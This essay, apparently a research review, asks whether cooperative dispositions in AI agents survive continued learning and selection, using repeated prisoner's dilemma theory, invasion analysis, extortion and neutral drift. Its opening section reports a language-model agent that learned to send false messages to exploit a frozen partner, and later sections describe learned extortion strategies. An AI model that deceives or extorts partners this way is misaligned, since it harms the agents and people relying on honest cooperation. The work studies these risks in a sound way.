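# Whether cooperative dispositions trained into AI agents survive continued learning with other agents

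## Dispositions, repeated games and the ways agents keep changing

In game theory, to cooperate is to give something up so that someone else benefits. In a social dilemma, a group does better when all its members cooperate than when none do, yet each member often earns more by holding back, whatever the others choose. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly meet one another in such situations, and developers can train them to cooperate. It is less clear what happens afterwards, when the agent or its partners may keep learning, or the people who run the agents may copy those that earn most and retire the rest. Most of what researchers know about this comes from two fields. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population according to their success. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs that learn by trial and error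 from numerical rewards, alongside other programs doing the same.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case. The researchers trained copies of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct further on a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide some coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then submit proposals at the same time. The pair earns most if both tell the truth and leave the coins to whoever values them more. Some copies were trained on the sum of both players' rewards and others on their own reward alone. Two summed-reward agents earned 49.9 each per round, close to the maximum, while two self-interested agents earned 27.5 each. When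 the two types played each other, the summed-reward agent earned 17.5 and the self-interested agent earned 50.6.

Nobody had updated the cooperator in that match. Its training was intact, and it still earned less than a defector earns among defectors. In another experiment the partner kept learning: Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, and trained a Qwen agent against it on the Qwen agent's own reward. After roughly 50 training steps the smaller model began to pull ahead, in some games with the false message that scissors beat rock. (The larger model ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to fool.)

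*Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes static agents, which stop developing once deployed, from continually learning agents, which keep learning. The frozen model was a static agent facing a continually learning one. The general question covers both kinds. Suppose an agent cooperates at the end of its training, at least with partners that cooperate, and some process then changes the agent, its partners or the mix of agents it meets in ways that depend on reward. Under what conditions does the cooperation last?

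### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. The running example here uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, from *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025). Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always better by 1. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

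In the repeated game, each round is followed by another with probability δ. With δ = 0.9, the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each round, weighted by the probability that play reaches that round, multiplied by 1 − δ. Multiplying by 1 − δ makes the result a weighted average per round, so it can be compared with the payoffs of a single round. With δ = 0.9, the first round carries a tenth of the weight and the later rounds carry the rest.

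Many results concern a special case, the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b, with b greater than c. The running example is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, but with 1 added to every payoff. Results about differences in payoff therefore apply to the example, with a cost-to-benefit ratio c/b of one third.

A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do in each round, given the history of play. The four most important strategies depend only on the previous round. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes each such strategy by its chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and its chance of cooperating after the partner defected.

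- ALLC, always cooperate, is (1, 1).
- ALLD, always defect, is (0, 0).
- TFT, tit-for-tat, is (1, 0): it copies the partner's last move.
- GTFT, generous tit-for-tat, also rewards cooperation every time but forgives some defections. With a forgiveness of one third it is (1, 1/3).

TFT and GTFT open with cooperation. If nobody makes a mistake, the payoffs per round to the strategy on the left are as follows.

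| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT | against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ALLD | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| GTFT | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

Against TFT, ALLD gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which gives 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. A cooperator would get 3. ALLD earns more against GTFT, 2.2, because GTFT sometimes forgives defection, but forgiveness helps when players make mistakes. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other copies the defection a round later, and they then take turns defecting, averaging about 2 each. Between two GTFT players, forgiveness soon restores cooperation. Without mistakes, ALLC, TFT and GTFT all earn 3 against one another, so when only these three are present, payoffs alone cannot stop ALLC from replacing TFT and GTFT.

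A game this simple may reveal little about deployed AI. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, argues that toy experiments with current language models are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave. The models' behaviour changes with wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, their training data probably includes the prisoner's dilemma, and they may detect that they are being tested. Piche and colleagues guarded against one of these problems by removing the game's name and relabelling the moves A and B. The objection doesn't apply to the mathematics, which describes the payoff from following a given rule, but only experiments can show whether a real agent follows any such rule.

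### Strategies, goals and learning rules

A disposition is a lasting tendency that training has put into an agent. Tilli distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Dispositions are a kind of propensity. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "disposition" to mean something like a character trait. They warn against anthropomorphism, but find describing AI systems this way increasingly meaningful as the systems behave in more open-ended ways.

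The simplest disposition is a fixed strategy, such as TFT. Training may instead give an agent a goal, such as maximizing its own payoff plus w times its partner's. A self-interested agent has w = 0, and the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split had w = 1. In one round of the running example, cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner 3, so an agent with this goal does better by cooperating whenever w exceeds one third, whether its partner cooperates or defects. This partly explains why the summed-reward agents were easy to exploit. In a repeated game, the same goal can lead to other strategies, because defecting now may get the partner to cooperate later.

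Goals can also take other forms. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on small synthetic datasets to act as either a purely self-interested player or a moral one. The moral player gives equal weight to its own interest and to a Kantian concern, which is roughly how things would go if everyone acted as it does.

The third possibility is a learning rule, which determines how an agent's strategy changes with experience. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) breaks such a rule into four parts: the strategies the agent may start from, a way of generating alternatives, one or more objectives for judging them, and a way of deciding which objective has priority at a given moment. The paper's selfish learner tries a slightly altered strategy and keeps it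 only if the learner's own payoff rises. A rival rule keeps changes that raise the two players' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart. A goal can therefore be one part of a learning rule, and two agents with the same rule may be playing quite different strategies at a given time, depending on whom they have met.

### What can change, and what it means to survive

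Further training changes an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cooperation survives if the updated agent still cooperates with partners that cooperate. If the original disposition was conditional, the agent must also still withhold cooperation from partners that defect. Testing the agent only against copies of itself can fail to reveal that it has stopped withholding cooperation from defectors, because it never meets a defector when all the copies cooperate.

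Selection acts on a population of agents that meet one another, and no individual agent has to change. Theorists describe the population by the share of agents using each strategy. Operators copy some agents and drop others, and a disposition survives if it keeps its share. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that worked this way. In each of ten generations, the top-earning half of the language-model agents stayed on, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Strategies may shift in such a design for reasons unrelated to success if newcomers tend to rewrite advice in one direction, so the 2026 experiment added a neutral condition for comparison.

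Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. The summed-reward agent that earned 17.5 was under competitive pressure only. Selection would have begun if someone had used those earnings to decide which agent to keep. The behaviour that selection promotes depends on the environment. In the baseline model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), where agents multiply according to their actions, the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, regardless of what the designers wanted.

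Agents can adapt within a conversation or match without new parameters or new agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which include language models, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half the matches were against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and the models were not told which they faced. Models trained against the random strategies learned to identify a partner from its moves and adjust to it within the match. Such an agent can have frozen parameters, which makes it static in the Foundation's sense, and still learn from one round to the next. Here, a cooperative disposition survives if the agent cooperates with a cooperative partner as readily late in a match as early on, and does so again in the next match. A fall in cooperation does not by itself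 show that the disposition has been lost, since TFT is meant to defect against ALLD from the second round onwards.

### Selection as an equation

The standard model of selection in a very large population is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its fitness (here, its average payoff) and f̄ the average fitness of the whole population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to both the gap and its current share. With the payoffs above, in a population that is half ALLC and half ALLD, ALLC earns 1.5 and ALLD earns 2.5. The average is 2, so defection spreads. In a population that is half TFT and half ALLD, TFT earns 1.95 and ALLD earns 1.15, so defection declines.

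Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the same equation from two different processes. In one, individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to fitness; in the other, they imitate better performers with a probability that rises with the expected gain. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* notes that imitators must be aware of the strategies around them and able to tell which earn more, while reproduction requires neither ability. With AI agents, an operator can make this comparison for them by reading a table of results.

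Real populations are finite, and luck matters in them. The Moran process describes a population of constant size N. At each step one agent, picked with a chance proportional to its fitness, produces a copy, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. If i agents play strategy A with fitness f and the rest have fitness g, the chance that A gains a member is, in the form *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) gives it,

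[i f / (i f + (N − i) g)] × (N − i)/N.

The first factor is the chance that an A player is copied, and the second is the chance that the copy replaces a non-A player. Suppose one ALLD player is among 19 TFT players and fitness equals payoff. The defector earns 1.3 and the others about 2.9, so at the next step the defector has a 2.2% chance of becoming two and a 4.9% chance of disappearing. It will probably die out. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's descendants or imitators take over the population. It is 1/N for a mutant that earns the same as everyone else, or 5% in a population of 20. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows that, if the strength of selection is held fixed, the noise fades as N grows and the Moran process approaches the replicator equation.

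Traulsen and Hauert stress that copying alone never brings back a strategy that has died out. García and Traulsen therefore give each new copy a small probability of being a mutant with a random strategy.

### How learning inside an agent differs from selection among agents

The equations for reinforcement learning and evolution look very similar. Policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, stores a preference for each action, converts the preferences into probabilities, and moves each preference in the direction that raises expected reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) derives that step for one-shot games. The change in a preference is the action's probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the agent's average. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population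 shares, so one can picture a single learner as a population of competing actions.

Other learning rules come even closer to the replicator equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out a 1997 theorem of Börgers and Sarin about a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it has just earned. In the limit of small steps, the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly over any fixed stretch of time. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, it earns more than any rare mutant strategy. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), earlier work proved that in symmetric games such strategies are also stable under policy gradient.

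Policy gradient and the replicator equation differ in speed, among other ways, because policy gradient applies the formula to preferences, not to the probabilities themselves. With two actions and a given payoff gap, the replicator equation changes the probability p of cooperating at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), while policy gradient changes it at a rate proportional to the square of that. At p = 0.01, the replicator rate is about 4% of its value at p = 0.5, and the policy gradient rate is less than 0.2% of its value there. An agent that has almost stopped cooperating will therefore be very slow to start again, even when cooperation has begun to yield the higher payoff.

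Imitation and gradient learning also search for strategies differently. Imitators copy one another's strategies whole, as Wolfe and Plotkin observe, so an imitator can switch from always cooperating (ALLC) to always defecting (ALLD) in one step but cannot adopt a strategy that nobody has. A gradient learner changes its strategy in small steps and may reach one that is new to the population. Selection also compares an agent's payoff with those of other agents, so it can remove an agent that could not have done better, whereas a gradient step compares an agent's payoff only with what that agent would have earned by behaving slightly differently.

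The correspondence does not settle what happens in the repeated game, where a learner adjusts both its overall rate of cooperation and its responses to its partner's past moves. There, imitation and gradient learning can lead to different outcomes. Wolfe and Plotkin cite simulations in which imitators with occasional mutations cycle endlessly between cooperation and defection, whereas their own gradient learners settle on ALLD if they all learn at the same rate. A result about one process is therefore at best weak evidence about the other.

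Another complication is that a self-interested learner treats its partners as a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this assumption is correct while the partners are frozen but false once everyone is learning, because each agent's update changes the problem the others face. The assumption held for the Qwen agent that trained against the frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which made its problem easier than that of two agents that both keep training.

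Learning and selection can also happen at the same time but at different speeds. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, players adjust their strategies in the short term under a fixed learning rule, and in the longer term they may switch to a rule that has been more successful. For AI agents, the fast process might be updates between matches, and the slow one might be a company's decision about which agent to keep using.

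## When a defector or exploiter can invade a cooperative population

Invasion analysis starts with a population of residents, agents that all use the same strategy. A few mutants with another strategy then appear, rare enough that all agents still meet residents almost all the time. Mutants spread if they earn more against residents than residents earn against one another, and die out if they earn less. If the two payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on how each type does against mutants.

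A mutant that spreads does not necessarily take over, because its payoff may fall as it becomes common. In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) systematically tested 16 strategies that respond to both players' last moves, with each as the resident against each of the other 15 as a mutant. The resident resisted invasion, the mutant replaced it, or the two settled into a stable mixture. They then tried to invade the mixtures too, and continued until no new mixtures appeared.

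### How long the game must be

A lone ALLD player in a population of ALLC earns 4 per round in the running example, while the residents earn 3. It invades no matter how long the game lasts, because ALLC never responds to what its partner does.

Against TFT, ALLD gets T in the first round and P in every later one, an average of (1 − δ)T + δP. TFT residents get R from one another. ALLD therefore cannot invade when

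δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example the threshold is 1/3, which corresponds to an expected length of only 1.5 rounds. At δ = 0.9, the defector earns 1.3 and the residents earn 3. In any donation game the threshold equals the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b.

Forgiveness raises the δ needed to keep ALLD out. Consider a strategy that opens with cooperation, always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. Its degree of reciprocity is 1 − q. This is how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. ALLD cannot invade when δ(1 − q) exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), so GTFT with q = 1/3 needs δ above 1/2. At δ = 0.9, such a strategy could forgive up to 63% of defections and still keep ALLD out.

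TFT has a harder time entering a population of defectors. A lone TFT player loses the first round of every match and earns 0.9, while the defectors earn 1. TFT does better as it becomes more common, because two TFT players earn 3 each when they meet. If TFT makes up a share x of the population, its average payoff is 3x + 0.9(1 − x) and that of ALLD is 1.3x + (1 − x). TFT earns more when 1.8x > 0.1, or when x is above about 5.6%. For other values of δ, the required share is (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is half the population at δ = 0.5 and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

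So each strategy, once common, can keep out a few agents playing the other. Under the replicator equation, TFT agents would disappear if they started as 4% of a population of defectors, but would take over if they started as 7%.

### What finite populations change

In a small population, luck can carry TFT past the point at which it starts to do better. Suppose a population of N agents follows the Moran process, and let fᵢ and gᵢ be the fitness of mutants and residents when there are i mutants. The fixation probability of a single mutant is then

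ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ)), with k running from 1 to N − 1.

Each ratio g/f is the chance of losing a mutant at the next step divided by the chance of gaining one. With 19 defectors, one TFT player and fitness equal to payoff, the TFT player earns less than the defectors. Two TFT players would still earn less (1.01 against 1.03), but three would earn more. The formula gives the single TFT player a 13% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant. Selection therefore works against the first TFT player but favours the replacement of ALLD by TFT over the whole process. A single defector has about a 0.003% chance of taking over a population with 19 TFT players, and a 32% chance with 19 ALLC players.

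In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated a smaller advantage for TFT. A single TFT mutant among 99 defectors had a fixation probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Their game had infinitely many rounds, so the loss in the first round had no effect on average payoffs, and a lone TFT player earned the same as the defectors. TFT players earned more only once there were at least two of them. Selection was also fairly weak, so payoffs had only a modest effect on who reproduced, and players carried out the wrong move 1% of the time.

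A resident is evolutionarily robust if no mutant has a fixation probability ρ above 1/N. This test is stricter than asking whether a rare mutant earns more, because it also detects mutants that do badly while rare but well once they become more common by chance.

### Extortion

TFT can hold off ALLD by returning its defections. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described subtler exploiters, which cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worth their partner's while. Their strategies are for games with no end and take account of both players' last moves. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. Press and Dyson showed that a player can choose these numbers so that its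 own average payoff s₁ and its partner's average payoff s₂ satisfy

αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0

whatever the partner does. Their proof uses determinants, hence the name zero-determinant strategies.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof, based on how the player's chance of cooperating changes from round to round. That chance starts at 1 if the player has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, and moves to one of the four probabilities. The player sets these probabilities so that the change always equals α times its own payoff in the last round, plus β times its partner's, plus γ. Over many rounds, the changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one, which is never more than 1 in size. The average change per round therefore shrinks to zero, so the same combination of the average payoffs, αs₁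 + βs₂ + γ, must also be zero. Because the four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, some of these relations are impossible. In particular, a player cannot fix its own payoff this way.

An extortioner uses this control to keep its surplus, the amount it earns above P, at χ times its partner's, where χ is greater than 1. In the running example with χ = 3, if the game never ends, one such strategy is (0.6, 0), which cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperated and never after the partner defected. Against ALLC it earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, while ALLC earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so their surpluses are 2.4 and 0.8. A partner that cooperates in a fraction y of rounds earns 1 + 0.8y, so its best response is to cooperate every time. Whenever the partner raises its payoff by cooperating more, the extortioner's payoff rises three times as much.

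A learner that considers only its own reward will therefore give in to extortion. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that took small steps to raise its own score against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5, using the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 and the learner ended with 1.59. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which more than half of the extortionate computer players eventually averaged more against people than mutual cooperation pays, though extortion beat generosity only when play was long enough and people knew their partner was a computer. Agents can also learn extortion without being programmed to use it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how agents discovered zero-determinant extortion in 2022 through opponent shaping, which is training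 that takes account of how an agent's actions change what its partner learns.

Extortion does much worse once extortioners are common enough to meet each other. Each tries to hold its surplus at three times the other's, and both can succeed only if both surpluses are zero, so two extortioners earn 1 each, the same as two defectors. Even ALLC can invade a population of extortioners, because it earns 1.8 against them. In the running example, the population settles at one third extortioners and two thirds ALLC, where both average 2.6. ALLD can then invade this mix, because it would earn 3. An extortioner cannot invade a population of TFT, since it earns 1 against TFT while the residents earn 3 against each other.

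Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same weakness in a zero-determinant strategy that fixes its partner's payoff at 2. They matched it with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. The zero-determinant player won every match, by 2.455 to 2. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two zero-determinant players hold each other to 2. Under the replicator equation, win-stay, lose-shift therefore drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting mix they tried.

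Exploiters can overcome this weakness if they recognise one another. Adami and Hintze gave their exploiters a tag that let them identify and cooperate with each other, and the tagged version could displace ALLD once it made up more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can copy the tag. Very small populations also favour exploiters. In a population of two, each player's only partner is its rival, so whoever wins the match has the higher fitness. With the parameter values Hilbe and colleagues used, extortion did well only in populations of ten or fewer.

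The exception that looks most relevant to AI is a game between two separate populations, where extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and symbionts that evolved at different speeds. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and, in one case, took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Agents from two developers could be in a similar position if one developer updates its agents much more often than the other. Changing slowly would then help an agent that already extorts, although it did not help the frozen cooperator in Trust-and-Split.

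### Why generous strategies resist invasion

Generous strategies, by contrast, lose matches but do well in populations. If the (0.6, 0) extortioner plays GTFT in a game with no end, the extortioner earns 2.33 and GTFT earns 1.44. But GTFT players earn 3 from one another, so the extortioner cannot invade while it is rare.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which zero-determinant strategies are evolutionarily robust against every possible mutant, including mutants with longer memories. The answer was a class of generous ones. A generous player allows both players to earn R, but if anything goes wrong it falls further below R than its partner does. The partner's shortfall is a fixed fraction k of the generous player's own. For weak selection and a game with no end, Stewart and Plotkin proved that such a strategy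 is robust if and only if

k ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

The bound is 0.54 for a population of 20 and approaches one half as the population grows. It approaches one half because, in a large population under weak selection, the criterion amounts to comparing payoffs when mutants make up a third of the population. The most dangerous kind of mutant cooperates fully with its own kind. At that share, such a mutant meets residents two thirds of the time, and a resident meets mutants one third of the time. The mutant therefore suffers its shortfall twice as often as the resident does, so it earns more only if each of its shortfalls is less than half the resident's.

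A strategy that forgives too often is not robust. GTFT with a forgiveness of one third has k = 0.43, which is slightly too generous. In a population of 100, a forgiveness of 28% would just meet the condition for robustness, far less than the 63% that would still keep out ALLD at δ = 0.9. The two figures assume different game lengths, but even if the game never ended, ALLD could not invade until forgiveness reached two thirds. ALLD is a weak test of robustness because defectors do badly with one another.

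Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations with b = 3 and c = 1, drawing mutants at random from all strategies that respond to both players' last moves. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. But a mutant can still replace a robust resident at the neutral rate of 1/N, so robustness doesn't protect against neutral drift.

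### Mutants that the test leaves out

If an invasion test covers only a list of mutants, a population that passes it may still be invaded by mutants not on the list. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.6, ALLD earns 2.6 against TFT and cannot invade, since the residents earn 3. But a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 3.125, so it can invade. No complete list of mutants exists for language models, because they can also exploit a partner through messages, as the agent trained by Piche and colleagues did.

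Testing mutants one at a time also misses what they can do together. In the running example at δ = 0.9, consider a TFT population with two mutants, a suspicious TFT that opens with defection and a tolerant TFT that defects only after two defections in a row. The suspicious mutant earns 2.1 against TFT, so it cannot invade alone. On its own, the tolerant mutant earns exactly what TFT earns. But against the suspicious mutant, TFT earns 1.9 because the two take turns defecting, while the tolerant mutant ignores the opening defection and earns 2.7. The tolerant mutant therefore outearns TFT as long as suspicious mutants keep appearing.

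Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without random choices can be evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* qualifies this result, since such a strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. TFT does not meet the second condition, because a TFT player would earn more by forgiving a partner's accidental defection than by starting a round of retaliation. Mutants can also arrive in sequence, with a neutral one making it possible for a defector to invade. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that no equilibrium is safe from this when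 the available strategies are not limited.

A strategy that fails the test may not disappear soon, because a suitable mutant has to appear first. Baek and colleagues found that, at intermediate costs, weak selection most favoured a strategy that cooperates only after its partner has exploited it. ALLD would earn more in a population of such players, but a mutant whose cooperation probabilities are drawn at random from the full range almost never plays ALLD. How often mutants appear also matters. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports that many simulated prisoner's dilemmas stayed at low payoffs with 100 players and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000. All of them reached the maximum payoff with 1,000 players and a rate of 1 in 100, when several mutants were usually present at once.

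## How neutral drift removes the capacity to retaliate

If everyone in a population plays TFT and nobody makes mistakes, nobody ever defects, so TFT's rule for answering a defection is never used. An agent that loses this rule plays ALLC, but it still behaves exactly as its neighbours do and earns the same 3 per round. ALLC is therefore a neutral mutant of TFT, which selection neither removes nor spreads. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, describes ALLC's progress through a TFT population as a random walk.

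The loss matters once a defector arrives. Suppose ALLC makes up a share y of the population and TFT the rest. A rare ALLD player averages T against ALLC and (1 − δ)T + δP against TFT, while the residents earn R from one another, so ALLD spreads when

y > [R − ((1 − δ)T + δP)] / [δ(T − P)].

In the running example at δ = 0.9, this threshold is (3 − 1.3)/2.7, or about 63%. This equals the earlier limit on forgiveness, because a defector earns as much when 63% of agents never retaliate as when all of them forgive 63% of defections. The threshold is 33% at δ = 0.5, but games longer than the running example raise it only slightly, because it approaches two thirds as δ approaches 1.

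Invading defectors do not always take over, because they exploit ALLC more than they exploit TFT. Under the replicator equation, TFT's payoff exceeds the population average by d(1.8t − 0.1), where d is the share of ALLD and t the share of TFT. Defectors therefore make TFT more common as long as it starts above 5.6%. If they arrive when ALLC is at 70%, they peak at about 4% of the population and then die out, leaving ALLC at about 54%. If they arrive when ALLC is at 90%, they reach nearly 80% before TFT recovers, and in a small population the last few TFT players could easily disappear by chance in the meantime. Above about 94% ALLC, defection takes over even without such chance losses.

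### How far chance can carry a neutral mutant

Suppose a population of 20 under the Moran process starts with one ALLC mutant among 19 TFT players. ALLC passes the 63% threshold when it has 13 members. Because everyone has the same fitness, the number of ALLC players is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one at each step, so its expected value stays at 1. If p is the chance of reaching 13 before reaching 0, then 13p = 1, so p is 1/13, or 7.7%. When the mutant's descendants reach 13, they take 164 steps on average, or about eight replacements per agent.

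A larger population doesn't prevent this. With 1,000 agents the chance for each mutant falls to 1/630, but at a given mutation rate the population also produces 50 times as many mutants per generation as a population of 20. The two effects almost cancel. Size mainly slows each successful drift, which takes about 8 generations with 20 agents and about 416 with 1,000. (A generation here means N replacements.)

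### From Nash equilibrium to evolutionary stability

Game theorists use four increasingly strict definitions of stability, which differ mainly in how they treat ties. Here, Π(A, B) is the payoff to strategy A against strategy B, S is the resident strategy and M is any mutant.

- **Nash equilibrium:** no mutant earns more against the resident than the resident earns against itself, so Π(M, S) ≤ Π(S, S).
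- **Neutrally stable strategy:** in addition, if a mutant ties on that comparison, it earns no more against itself than the resident earns against it, so Π(M, M) ≤ Π(S, M).
- **Robustness against indirect invasions:** in addition, no series of neutral mutants leads to a population that some further mutant can invade.
- **Evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS):** any mutant that ties against the resident earns strictly less against itself than the resident earns against it. This rules out neutral mutants altogether.

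In a game with no end, ALLD is a Nash equilibrium but not neutrally stable, because TFT earns as much against ALLD as ALLD itself does, and earns more against TFT. TFT at δ = 0.9 is neutrally stable but not robust, because it is open to indirect invasion, in which ALLC drifts in first and then lets ALLD invade.

No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if players make no mistakes, a result that García and van Veelen credit to Selten and Hammerstein (1984). If a strategy makes no random choices, two copies of it always produce the same sequence of moves, so many possible histories never occur between them. A mutant that differs only in its response to one of these unreached histories earns the same payoff as the resident, whether the opponent is a resident or another mutant.

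Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof shows that such a tie can become an advantage without any drift. For example, tolerant TFT outearns TFT when suspicious TFT players are present. According to Brembs, the proof covers every strategy without random choices when δ exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), both one third in the running example. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the proof to strategies with random choices.

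### Ways out of every equilibrium

The absence of an ESS matters because a neutral mutant can drift in and give another mutant a selective advantage. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), by García and van Veelen, shows that this can happen at every equilibrium of a repeated game in which individual and collective interests conflict, if the continuation probability is high enough. No strategy or finite mixture of strategies is therefore robust against these indirect invasions.

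In any equilibrium with some cooperation, two residents produce a fixed sequence of moves. The proof uses a mutant that plays this sequence whatever its partner does. The mutant ties with the resident, because neither ever meets a departure from the sequence. But ALLD can defect against the mutant in every round without being punished, so it earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. In a TFT population, the mutant is ALLC. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) gives a version for strategies written as small machines, in which the mutant treats every defection as cooperation.

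Similar paths lead from defection to cooperation. García and van Veelen's example starts from ALLD, where suspicious TFT is a neutral mutant because it opens with defection and then copies ALLD's defections. A third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner afterwards. In the running example at δ = 0.9, it earns 0.81 against ALLD but 2.7 against suspicious TFT, which responds to the opening cooperation. It can invade once suspicious TFT exceeds about 10% of the population. Neutral drift therefore destabilises defection as well as cooperation. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), the working paper behind the theorem, concludes that populations will on average be reasonably cooperative.

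García and van Veelen ran simulations to test whether mutation would find these paths in practice, which an existence proof does not show. Each strategy was a finite automaton, a machine whose current state fixes its move and whose next state depends on the partner's move. Mutations could add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or redirect a transition, with no fixed limit on the number of states. The simulations used the payoffs from the running example, δ = 0.75, and one mutation per 10,000 offspring. García and van Veelen checked whether each common strategy was a Nash equilibrium by computing the best possible reply to it.

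Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria but still moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Selection is stronger in larger populations and stops mutants that earn less, so populations leave an equilibrium mainly through neutral mutants.

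### What mistakes change

This assumes that players always carry out their intended moves. If they sometimes defect by accident, even cooperators will retaliate against each other, and agents that can't retaliate may earn less. This can make some strategies evolutionarily stable, but not TFT. In a TFT population, mistakes favour ALLC because it ends the alternating defections that follow an accident. Occasional errors would therefore remove TFT's kind of retaliation faster than drift does.

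Better-designed retaliation avoids this problem. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse contrite TFT, which tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation, and a contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. After an accidental defection, the culprit accepts one defection in return, and both then go back to cooperating. With rare slips of this kind, contrite TFT is evolutionarily stable. Win-stay, lose-shift is too if T + δP < R + δR, which holds in the running example (4.9 < 5.7).

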